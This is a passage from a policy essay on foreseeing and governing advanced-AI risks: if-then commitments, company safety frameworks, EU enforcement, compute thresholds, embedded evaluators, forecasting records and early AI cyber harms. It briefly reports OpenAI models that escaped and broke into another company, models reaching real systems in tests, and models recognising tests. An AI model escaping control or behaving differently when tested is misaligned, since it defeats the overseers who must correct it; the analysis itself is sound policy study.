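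Nordmann would rather have adaptable institutions and people who are hard to surprise, like firefighters who train for a plane crashing into a power station. This is good advice for accidents that resemble earlier ones, but it helps less with a first catastrophe of its kind, because the firefighters know what to practise only from experience of crashes and fires. Guston replies, in a remark Nordmann quotes, that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future may also help present injustices continue.

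### Lazar's technological horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar accepts part of the objection and tries to design a kind of foresight that withstands it. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar proposes staying within a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about current AI and society. An AI agent that can do most office tasks falls within this horizon because it would plausibly extend existing systems, but a machine that grants unlimited wishes does not.

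Within the horizon, Lazar assumes that AI gains some capability and looks at the society that would receive it to identify particular hazards and opportunities, without predicting what will happen overall. For example, if agents become able to act for people online while a few large platforms still dominate the economy, those platforms will probably gain more power. The agents' designers can act on that risk whether or not the agents arrive when expected.

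Lazar denies that this feeds hype, because it keeps the "if" that Nordmann saw disappearing. It may still do so in practice, since a careful conditional in an essay can easily become a flat prediction in a headline. On scarcity, Lazar seems right to say that whether concern about one issue takes attention from another is an empirical question. Some measures, such as incident reporting, also help with both present and future harms.

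Lazar thinks AI particularly needs this kind of work because it is improving rapidly, its possible effects range from very good to very bad, developers can still shape it, and companies can deploy a new model to millions of people through a software update. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower. Lazar agrees that some of it will be, but points out that the companies funding AI research also own much of the software other organisations use.

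The hardest case is transformative AI, which would quickly change nearly every part of society. Lazar believes it is probably within the horizon, because it may well come from the same companies and resemble today's systems. But the method holds society roughly fixed while varying what AI can do, and transformative AI would change both. Lazar recognises this and suggests studying how the change would unfold step by step instead of describing the world afterwards. This is sensible, but each step adds another assumption. The horizon therefore gives the firmest guidance on the next generation of systems and much weaker guidance on the catastrophes that supporters of restriction fear most.

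### Whether these exercises change decisions

There is little evidence that organised foresight has changed decisions about advanced AI. Ojanen and colleagues report no decision that their Delphi study influenced. The clearest influence that Perset and colleagues describe is that the EU, the United States and the UN use the OECD's definition of an AI system in their rules or guidance. That achievement came from officials negotiating a text rather than from foresight.

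Guston gives better examples, though on a smaller scale. Researchers building a device to detect disease before symptoms appear changed the focus of their work after taking part in a scenario workshop. The studies inside laboratories also changed what some scientists did. In both cases the evidence comes from the centre that ran the exercise. The 2008 citizens' forum showed that Americans could deliberate well about an unfamiliar technology, but Guston asked who would ever run one "with the goal of directly influencing policy".

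Lazar cites algorithmic bias as a success for foresight. Researchers warned early that machine learning could discriminate against minorities, proposed remedies, and argued against using systems they could not fix. Lazar believes this is why the damage has been smaller than many people feared. That is plausible, though nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings. Some of the most influential research also tested products already on sale, so the effort was partly a response to existing harm.

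Citizens' assemblies have a stronger record outside AI. In 2016, Ireland's parliament set up an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens, who recommended liberalising the abortion law. After a parliamentary committee considered the proposal, the government held a referendum in 2018, and about two thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The nearest equivalent for AI may be in Taiwan, where the digital ministry consulted about 450 randomly selected people in March 2024 on how to deal with AI-generated fraud and disinformation. That July, legislators passed a law that made online platforms liable for some fraudulent advertisements. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time of the assembly, credits it with shaping the law. However, the assembly was responding to an existing harm, since fake advertisements were already cheating people.

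In both countries, public authorities had asked for the advice and had a decision to make. Perset and colleagues similarly recommend holding public consultations only when the public can still influence the outcome, leaders are committed to considering what they hear, and there is enough time and money to use it. Few foresight exercises on advanced AI seem to meet these conditions. Before starting, their organisers could at least ask a government to name the decision the exercise will inform and the date by which officials will respond.

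## The case for deciding in advance what will trigger action

During an emergency, people rarely agree on whether it is time to act. Supporters of advance triggers want companies and governments to settle that question beforehand through if-then commitments.

### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, 2024) is the best-known early account of this idea, which Karnofsky had helped the independent tester METR develop the year before. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or even further development if those safeguards are not ready.

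Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The trigger might be reached if someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, would have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe with the model's advice. A developer could release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer would also have to store the weights where terrorists were very unlikely to steal them, and should not keep the model if it could not do so.

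People who disagree about the odds of harm can still agree to test for a dangerous capability and pay for safeguards only if it appears. Suppose that testing costs 2, safeguards cost 100, and the safeguards would prevent damage of 1,000 if the capability appeared. Someone who puts the chance of the capability at 1% would not pay for safeguards today, because they would spend 100 to save 10 on average. But they would accept the conditional promise, which saves the same 10 for an average cost of 3 (2 for testing, plus a 1% chance of paying 100). Someone who puts the chance at 50% would be willing to pay 100 today, but the promise gives them the same protection for an average of 52.

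This agreement depends on good tests. If the tests detect the capability only half the time, the sceptic still gains a little from the promise, but the worried person would do better to adopt the safeguards now. Karnofsky accepts that people who think the risk is huge and imminent will probably find if-then commitments too weak, because nobody can fully rule out that a model has a dangerous capability.

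Nobody can safely test the weapons trigger directly, so Karnofsky describes several substitutes. Researchers could set volunteers harmless laboratory work, or have a human expert advise novices by chat to learn where advice helps most. The simplest substitute is to ask the model questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test probably can't do the much harder real task, but a model that passes might not be able to either. These tests therefore become less useful as models improve. Anthropic was in roughly this position with Claude Opus 4. Developers can leave a margin by acting when tests suggest the capability is close.

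If-then commitments suit sudden harms that someone can prevent. Karnofsky thinks they are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, where it may be better to notice a bad trend and respond. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.)

### One trigger in Anthropic's policy

A frontier safety framework is a company's published set of commitments about what will trigger action. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research.

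AI systems could take over AI research and improve their successors so fast that every other danger arrives sooner. Anthropic will consider the threshold for this threat met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). A doubling in the speed of AI progress would also meet it, if automated research plausibly explains much of the change. The new speed must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI.

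Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used for training and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which together amount to a ninefold increase. At double speed, a year would bring an 81-fold increase.

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so its experts assess the evidence and publish their reasoning in a risk report every three to six months. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any model it has publicly analysed, the company has 30 days to publish a separate analysis.

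Anthropic has one list of safeguards for itself and a more demanding one for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Under the industry list, a developer should make a strong argument that neither thieves backed by a leading state nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic hopes to bring the industry up to this standard but does not promise to meet it alone.

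The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees. The board and the trust must approve the risk report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

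If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic's response depends on its competitors. It promises to delay development and release if it has or is about to have a model past this threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also aims to follow the industry list where it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing.

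### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. A revision in February 2026 removed that promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the revision the most significant update to the policy so far. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, had pushed for the change.

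Anthropic now argues that if one company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. That may well be true, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. It also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and it gave up the commitment before ever having to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically abandoned hard commitments, though he prefers that it do so openly rather than quietly break them later.

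OpenAI loosened its promise earlier. Its 2023 framework allowed it to release only models that it rated "medium" risk or below with safeguards in place. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI changed this in April 2025 and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), still requires the company to halt development at the critical level until it has worked out adequate safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, on its legal duties, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

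Google DeepMind never made quite as firm a promise. In 2024 it said that if safeguards were not ready, it would pause development or release "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, adds "tracked capability levels" to the critical levels the company already used. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the new version an improvement but finds its governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

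| | Earlier promise | Latest revisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Delay if clearly in the lead; otherwise consider pausing (2026) |
| **OpenAI** | Release only models at "medium" risk or below | Consider releasing riskier models with safeguards, or after a rival does (2025); legal duties set out separately (2026) |
| **Google DeepMind** | Hold development or release, or add other protocols | More capability levels to track and a section on governance (2026) |

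METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development in eight companies' policies, including these three. That list appears to predate Anthropic's February revision. Even a company with such a condition can leave itself a lot of discretion.

### How European law makes the promises binding

Karnofsky expected voluntary commitments to fail eventually under commercial pressure. In 2024, he guessed that governments might be able to write regulations based on these commitments within about two years, and the European Union has done so in about that time.

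The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could do large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. Because they are very general, the EU had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them.

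A company that signs the code's chapter on safety writes a framework much like the voluntary ones. It must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines levels of danger, says which safeguards it will need at each level, and explains how it will decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must add safeguards, or else hold back or withdraw the model. It also sends the EU's AI Office its framework and a report on each model.

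Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show its compliance another way.

The European Commission has only been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

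The European code seems to have restored at least one trigger. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it stopped assessing manipulation under it and relied on its terms of service instead, Fortune reported. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the second document from May 2026, has a section on harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) says the document shows how its practices align with the code and California's law.

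The main weakness is that companies still propose their own limits. A company that sets a lenient standard for acceptable risk and follows it has kept its promise, and the AI Office then has to argue that the standard is too low. Because companies have separate documents for legal compliance, their most ambitious voluntary promises may also stay outside the law. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires, and it can presumably drop those more easily.

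### Computing power as a trigger

Regulators need to know which models to look at before anyone has tested them. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that point or learning that it will. California's threshold is 10²⁶, ten times as high. Both thresholds are only rough guides to what a model will be able to do.

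In December 2026, training compute turned out to be a rougher guide to capability than many people had thought. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In many cases it had used considerably less.

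A Claude model below that threshold would not count as a frontier model in California, even if Anthropic's other models bring the company under the state's law. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may well exceed the threshold. The original post raised the more worrying possibility that developers could train dangerous models on computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Many proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring large clusters and would not work in that case.

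Lowering the training-compute threshold would help for a while. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers since June. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible. But if algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

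The EU's rules are better suited to this problem because training a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations only creates a presumption that it poses systemic risk. The provider can contest that presumption, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less computing power. Regulators can then use computing power to identify which providers must answer questions, and use tests of each model to decide which safeguards it needs.

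OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss as well, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one tenth would have a loss of about 2.3. Companies would agree on common limits and promise not to train models to a loss below each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

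A limit on loss has the advantage that a company cannot avoid it by using computing power more efficiently. Kaplan welcomes the proposal and published Anthropic's figures in response, but thinks a complete system would have to make up for several drawbacks. One likely problem is that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

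### Who decides that a trigger has been reached

A company that sets its own triggers can move them. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some revisions are sensible because people learn more about the risks, but the timing can be suspicious. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats its security standard had to cover, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard.

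Anthropic and OpenAI now make promises that depend on what their rivals do. Karnofsky suggested such "escape clauses" in 2024 so that careful developers would not fall behind careless ones. But each company then has to know what the others are building, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply. Two companies might both be willing to stop but carry on because neither can check the other. Any trigger that relies on tests is also less dependable if models can recognise when they are being tested.

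The trigger for automated research has already caused a disagreement. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The company had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used, and METR thought the sample and questions were too poor to reveal much about the overall risk.

METR then investigated from inside the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly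 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling, is well inside that range.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in the filing for its share sale.

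Cotra also explains why a trigger based on overall progress goes off late. Overall progress depends on computing power as well as algorithms, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Speeding up researchers' work has a diluted effect on algorithms because researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the change is due to AI, Cotra estimates that labour must speed up 4 to 9 times, rising to about 10 times because good ideas become harder to find. These numbers are rough, but Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

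On this estimate, AI would be making researchers about ten times as productive by the time the threshold was crossed. Anthropic accepts in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. Crossing the threshold would require an external review of any heavily redacted risk report. It would require a delay in development only if Anthropic were clearly ahead of its competitors and could not make a strong case for safety.

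### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators are the best available answer to the complaint that companies evaluate themselves. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had also joined a White House accord under which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

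In mid-November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Having evaluators with inside access is better than relying on a company's own report. They can see models before release, look at how staff use them, and say publicly that a threshold may have been crossed when the company has not said so. They might also help with the problem of rivals. Since METR works inside both companies, each could be more confident that the other was keeping a shared promise, provided the agreements let METR report enough.

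METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is plausible and would itself be a safety concern. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

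METR is also judging a kind of policy that it helped to design. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, which deals with the most obvious conflict of interest. But few organisations have the necessary skills, and those few depend on the companies for access.

The evaluators also cannot block a company's decision. If METR thinks a trigger has been reached and Anthropic disagrees, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still decide. The European Commission can overrule them for models on the EU market. In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary a similar power if Congress passed it.

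## Can large-scale AI harms be foreseen?

With a trigger, nobody has to predict when a dangerous capability will arrive, but somebody still has to predict which capabilities will be dangerous. The other positions also rely on forecasts. People who want restriction think a catastrophe is a realistic prospect, while people who want to wait expect the first serious harms to be small enough to learn from.

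When a harm could not happen without some new capability, a forecast of the harm is really two forecasts multiplied together:

P(harm by 2030) = P(capability by 2030) × P(harm by 2030, if the capability arrives by then)

If a forecaster gives a capability an 80% chance of arriving before 2030, and a 5% chance of causing harm by then if it does arrive, the forecaster should put the chance of that harm at 4%. Both estimates depend on the deadline, and a capability that arrives in late 2029 leaves little time for anyone to misuse it before 2030. Forecasters who predict capabilities well may still be bad at predicting what people will do with them.

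### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, made the most thorough attempt to forecast an AI catastrophe. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 people. About half were superforecasters, who have an excellent record on questions about the next year or two, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or related subjects. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated again and revised their forecasts.

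Participants could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for the distant questions the institute asked participants to guess what the others would forecast, and rewarded the best guesses. Those who guessed well tended to think the risks were lower. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, warns that this may not mean much. Superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

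The table gives the median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction from AI. Catastrophe means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe: superforecasters** | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| **Catastrophe: AI experts** | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| **Extinction: superforecasters** | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
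| **Extinction: AI experts** | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

AI experts' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters'. Experts were also more pessimistic about other dangers, but the two groups disagreed most about AI.

In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. So the two groups seem to disagree mostly about what very capable AI would do, and less about whether it will exist. This conclusion is tentative, because only about 20 experts answered, and their median was only three times as high when the question instead assumed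 AI that made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year.

In their written arguments, sceptical participants said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult because millions of people live in remote places. They also said that humans would defend themselves and would not hand critical systems to AI. Worried participants replied that people would hand over these systems because doing so would be much more efficient, and that a hostile AI might need to succeed only once.

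Months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where events could soon prove them wrong. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two groups remained far apart after eight weeks of readings, written debate and video calls.

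The experts were not a representative sample. In comments on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading danger. The wording of a question can also greatly change the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in…") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought wording would affect tournament participants less, which is plausible, but nobody had tested it.

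Treating either 12% or 2% as a measurement would therefore be a mistake. But when asked the more practical question of where to spend an extra $10,000 on preventing existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### The record on capability

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about AI's scores on tests, and both groups had expected much slower progress. The figures below, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are the probabilities each group had given to the actual results.

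| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| **MATH (competition mathematics)** | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| **MMLU (exam questions in many subjects)** | 7.2% | 25% |
| **QuALITY (questions about long texts)** | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025** | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, which counts in their favour. But all four results reflect the same general improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Forecasters can also overestimate technological progress. Both groups expected green technology to advance much faster than it did. For direct air capture in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide removed and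 the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. This suggests that extrapolating current trends is a reasonable way for a government to forecast AI capabilities.

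Progress since then has been faster still. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4, its hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A plan made in mid-2025 on the assumption that such problems would stay hard for several years would have been out of date in about 14 months.

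The institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Being closer on capability therefore doesn't show that someone is also right about catastrophe. The results give sceptics no grounds to dismiss the worried experts as bad forecasters, but they don't mean that events have vindicated those experts' view of the risk.

### Cyberattacks

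Cyberattacks offer the best available test of harm forecasts, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) put dates and probabilities on its warnings. In January 2024 it judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of roughly 95% or more. The NCSC extended the forecast in May 2025 with *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, said that AI would transform attack and defence within months.

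| Forecast | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks by early 2026 (January 2024) | The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but dated it from September 2026 |
| Attackers will mostly improve existing methods (2024 and 2025) | The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness |
| Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely by 2027 (May 2025) | People still chose the targets in the campaigns the FBI described, but OpenAI's escaped models had broken into another company by themselves |
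| AI will transform attack and defence within months (June 2026) | Software companies were fixing flaws at record rates, and AI-assisted attacks had risen |

The NCSC was right about the direction and methods, but its timing is harder to judge. The marked rise began about eight months after the first forecast's two-year period ended. However, the NCSC had never said how large an increase it expected, so a smaller rise before 2026 would have fulfilled the forecast. Whether the third forecast failed depends on what counts as an "advanced" attack. Over the summer, models from several companies reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

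The harm was also slow to show up in the evidence. In August, American agencies warned of an "active threat" to the industrial controllers that run pumps and other equipment (Greig, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, 2026). The attackers were scouting for targets and building tools with AI. But on 22 September, Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the surge in software fixes (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). This was still true when the NCSC published its annual report on 3 November (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-driven attacks and dated it from September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Perhaps AI-assisted attacks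 grew while the total did not, or perhaps it took two months for enough reports to accumulate. Either way, a government waiting for the NCSC to confirm the harm would have missed its first two months.

On 5 December the FBI said that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting critical infrastructure organisations worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October (Skinner, in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). The FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents (ThreatRoundup, 2026). Much of the concern was about ARTEX, a free tool that uses AI to test a network's defences. Attackers were abusing it within weeks of its release in July. GitHub no longer hosted it after 8 October, but a search found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after that date. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate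 testers.

These reports confirm that AI has made attacks faster and cheaper, but they do not describe a catastrophe. The NCSC thinks ordinary good security would have prevented nearly every attack it saw. The harm is therefore hard to forecast from AI's capabilities alone, because it also depends on how many hospitals and water companies install their updates.

### Young workers' jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The five-year deadline falls in 2030, so the prediction could still come true, but if it is right, there should be signs of it by now.

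Some large-scale AI harms may be foreseeable. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) reports a similar pattern for hiring. Since late 2022, French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations, but the total number of people in work had not discernibly fallen.

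Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Young Canadians were also having more trouble getting hired in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy, or anything else that hurts beginners generally, could therefore look like an effect of AI to someone who studied only the exposed jobs. The American and French studies compare exposed with less exposed jobs, which partly addresses this problem. But technology companies also hired unusually heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, and many of their jobs are highly exposed.

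People who warned about young workers were probably right about who would be affected first, but the size of Amodei's forecast still looks very far off. Companies usually stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, so hiring can fall for some time before total employment does. The French figures are therefore what one would expect either early in a large change or from a small one.

### Warnings that have not come true

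Experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, published in January of that year, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum was especially worried about AI-generated falsehoods, with billions of people due to vote. As expected, by the end of the year almost anyone could make a convincing fake recording of a politician. But researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, who followed the 2024 elections, found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result of the American presidential election. They added that there was too little data on how such material affects voters. The large effect that many people feared does not seem to have happened, though a small one could have gone unnoticed.

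In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become very good at many of the tasks involved, but radiologists do much besides reading scans, and hospitals still want a doctor to be responsible for the diagnosis. In 2025 Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress that American hospitals were short of radiologists and that training programmes were offering a record number of places, so a young doctor who had believed Hinton's warning would have given up a good career.

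In both cases, the forecast of the capability was much better than the forecast of its consequences. The same could be true of AI-assisted biological weapons, where models do well in laboratory tests but nobody has documented a mass-casualty attack. However, most warnings about such an attack have no deadline, so the absence of an attack so far cannot prove them wrong.

### How often past warnings were false alarms

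We would have reason to distrust warnings about AI if regulators in other fields had usually acted on dangers that turned out to be imaginary. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a study by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, examines how common such mistakes were. It builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

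The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This produced 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as genuine only if a regulator had taken measures against a suspected risk, and if later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the activity did not pose that risk. Just four cases passed:

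- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin as a possible cause of cancer.
- The US Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow irradiation of food, which kills germs.

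About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In most of the others, regulators had never acted, the critics had looked at only one part of the risk, or the dispute was about a precaution that created a new danger.

The swine flu case shows that sensible people can raise a false alarm. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and experts believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. About 40 million people received the vaccine and some died as a result, but the epidemic never came. One government adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed the idea, apparently because some members thought distribution would take too long.

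Hansen and Tickner's method is too weak to support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the original study had labelled highly uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. A study using such criteria would find few false alarms even if there were many.

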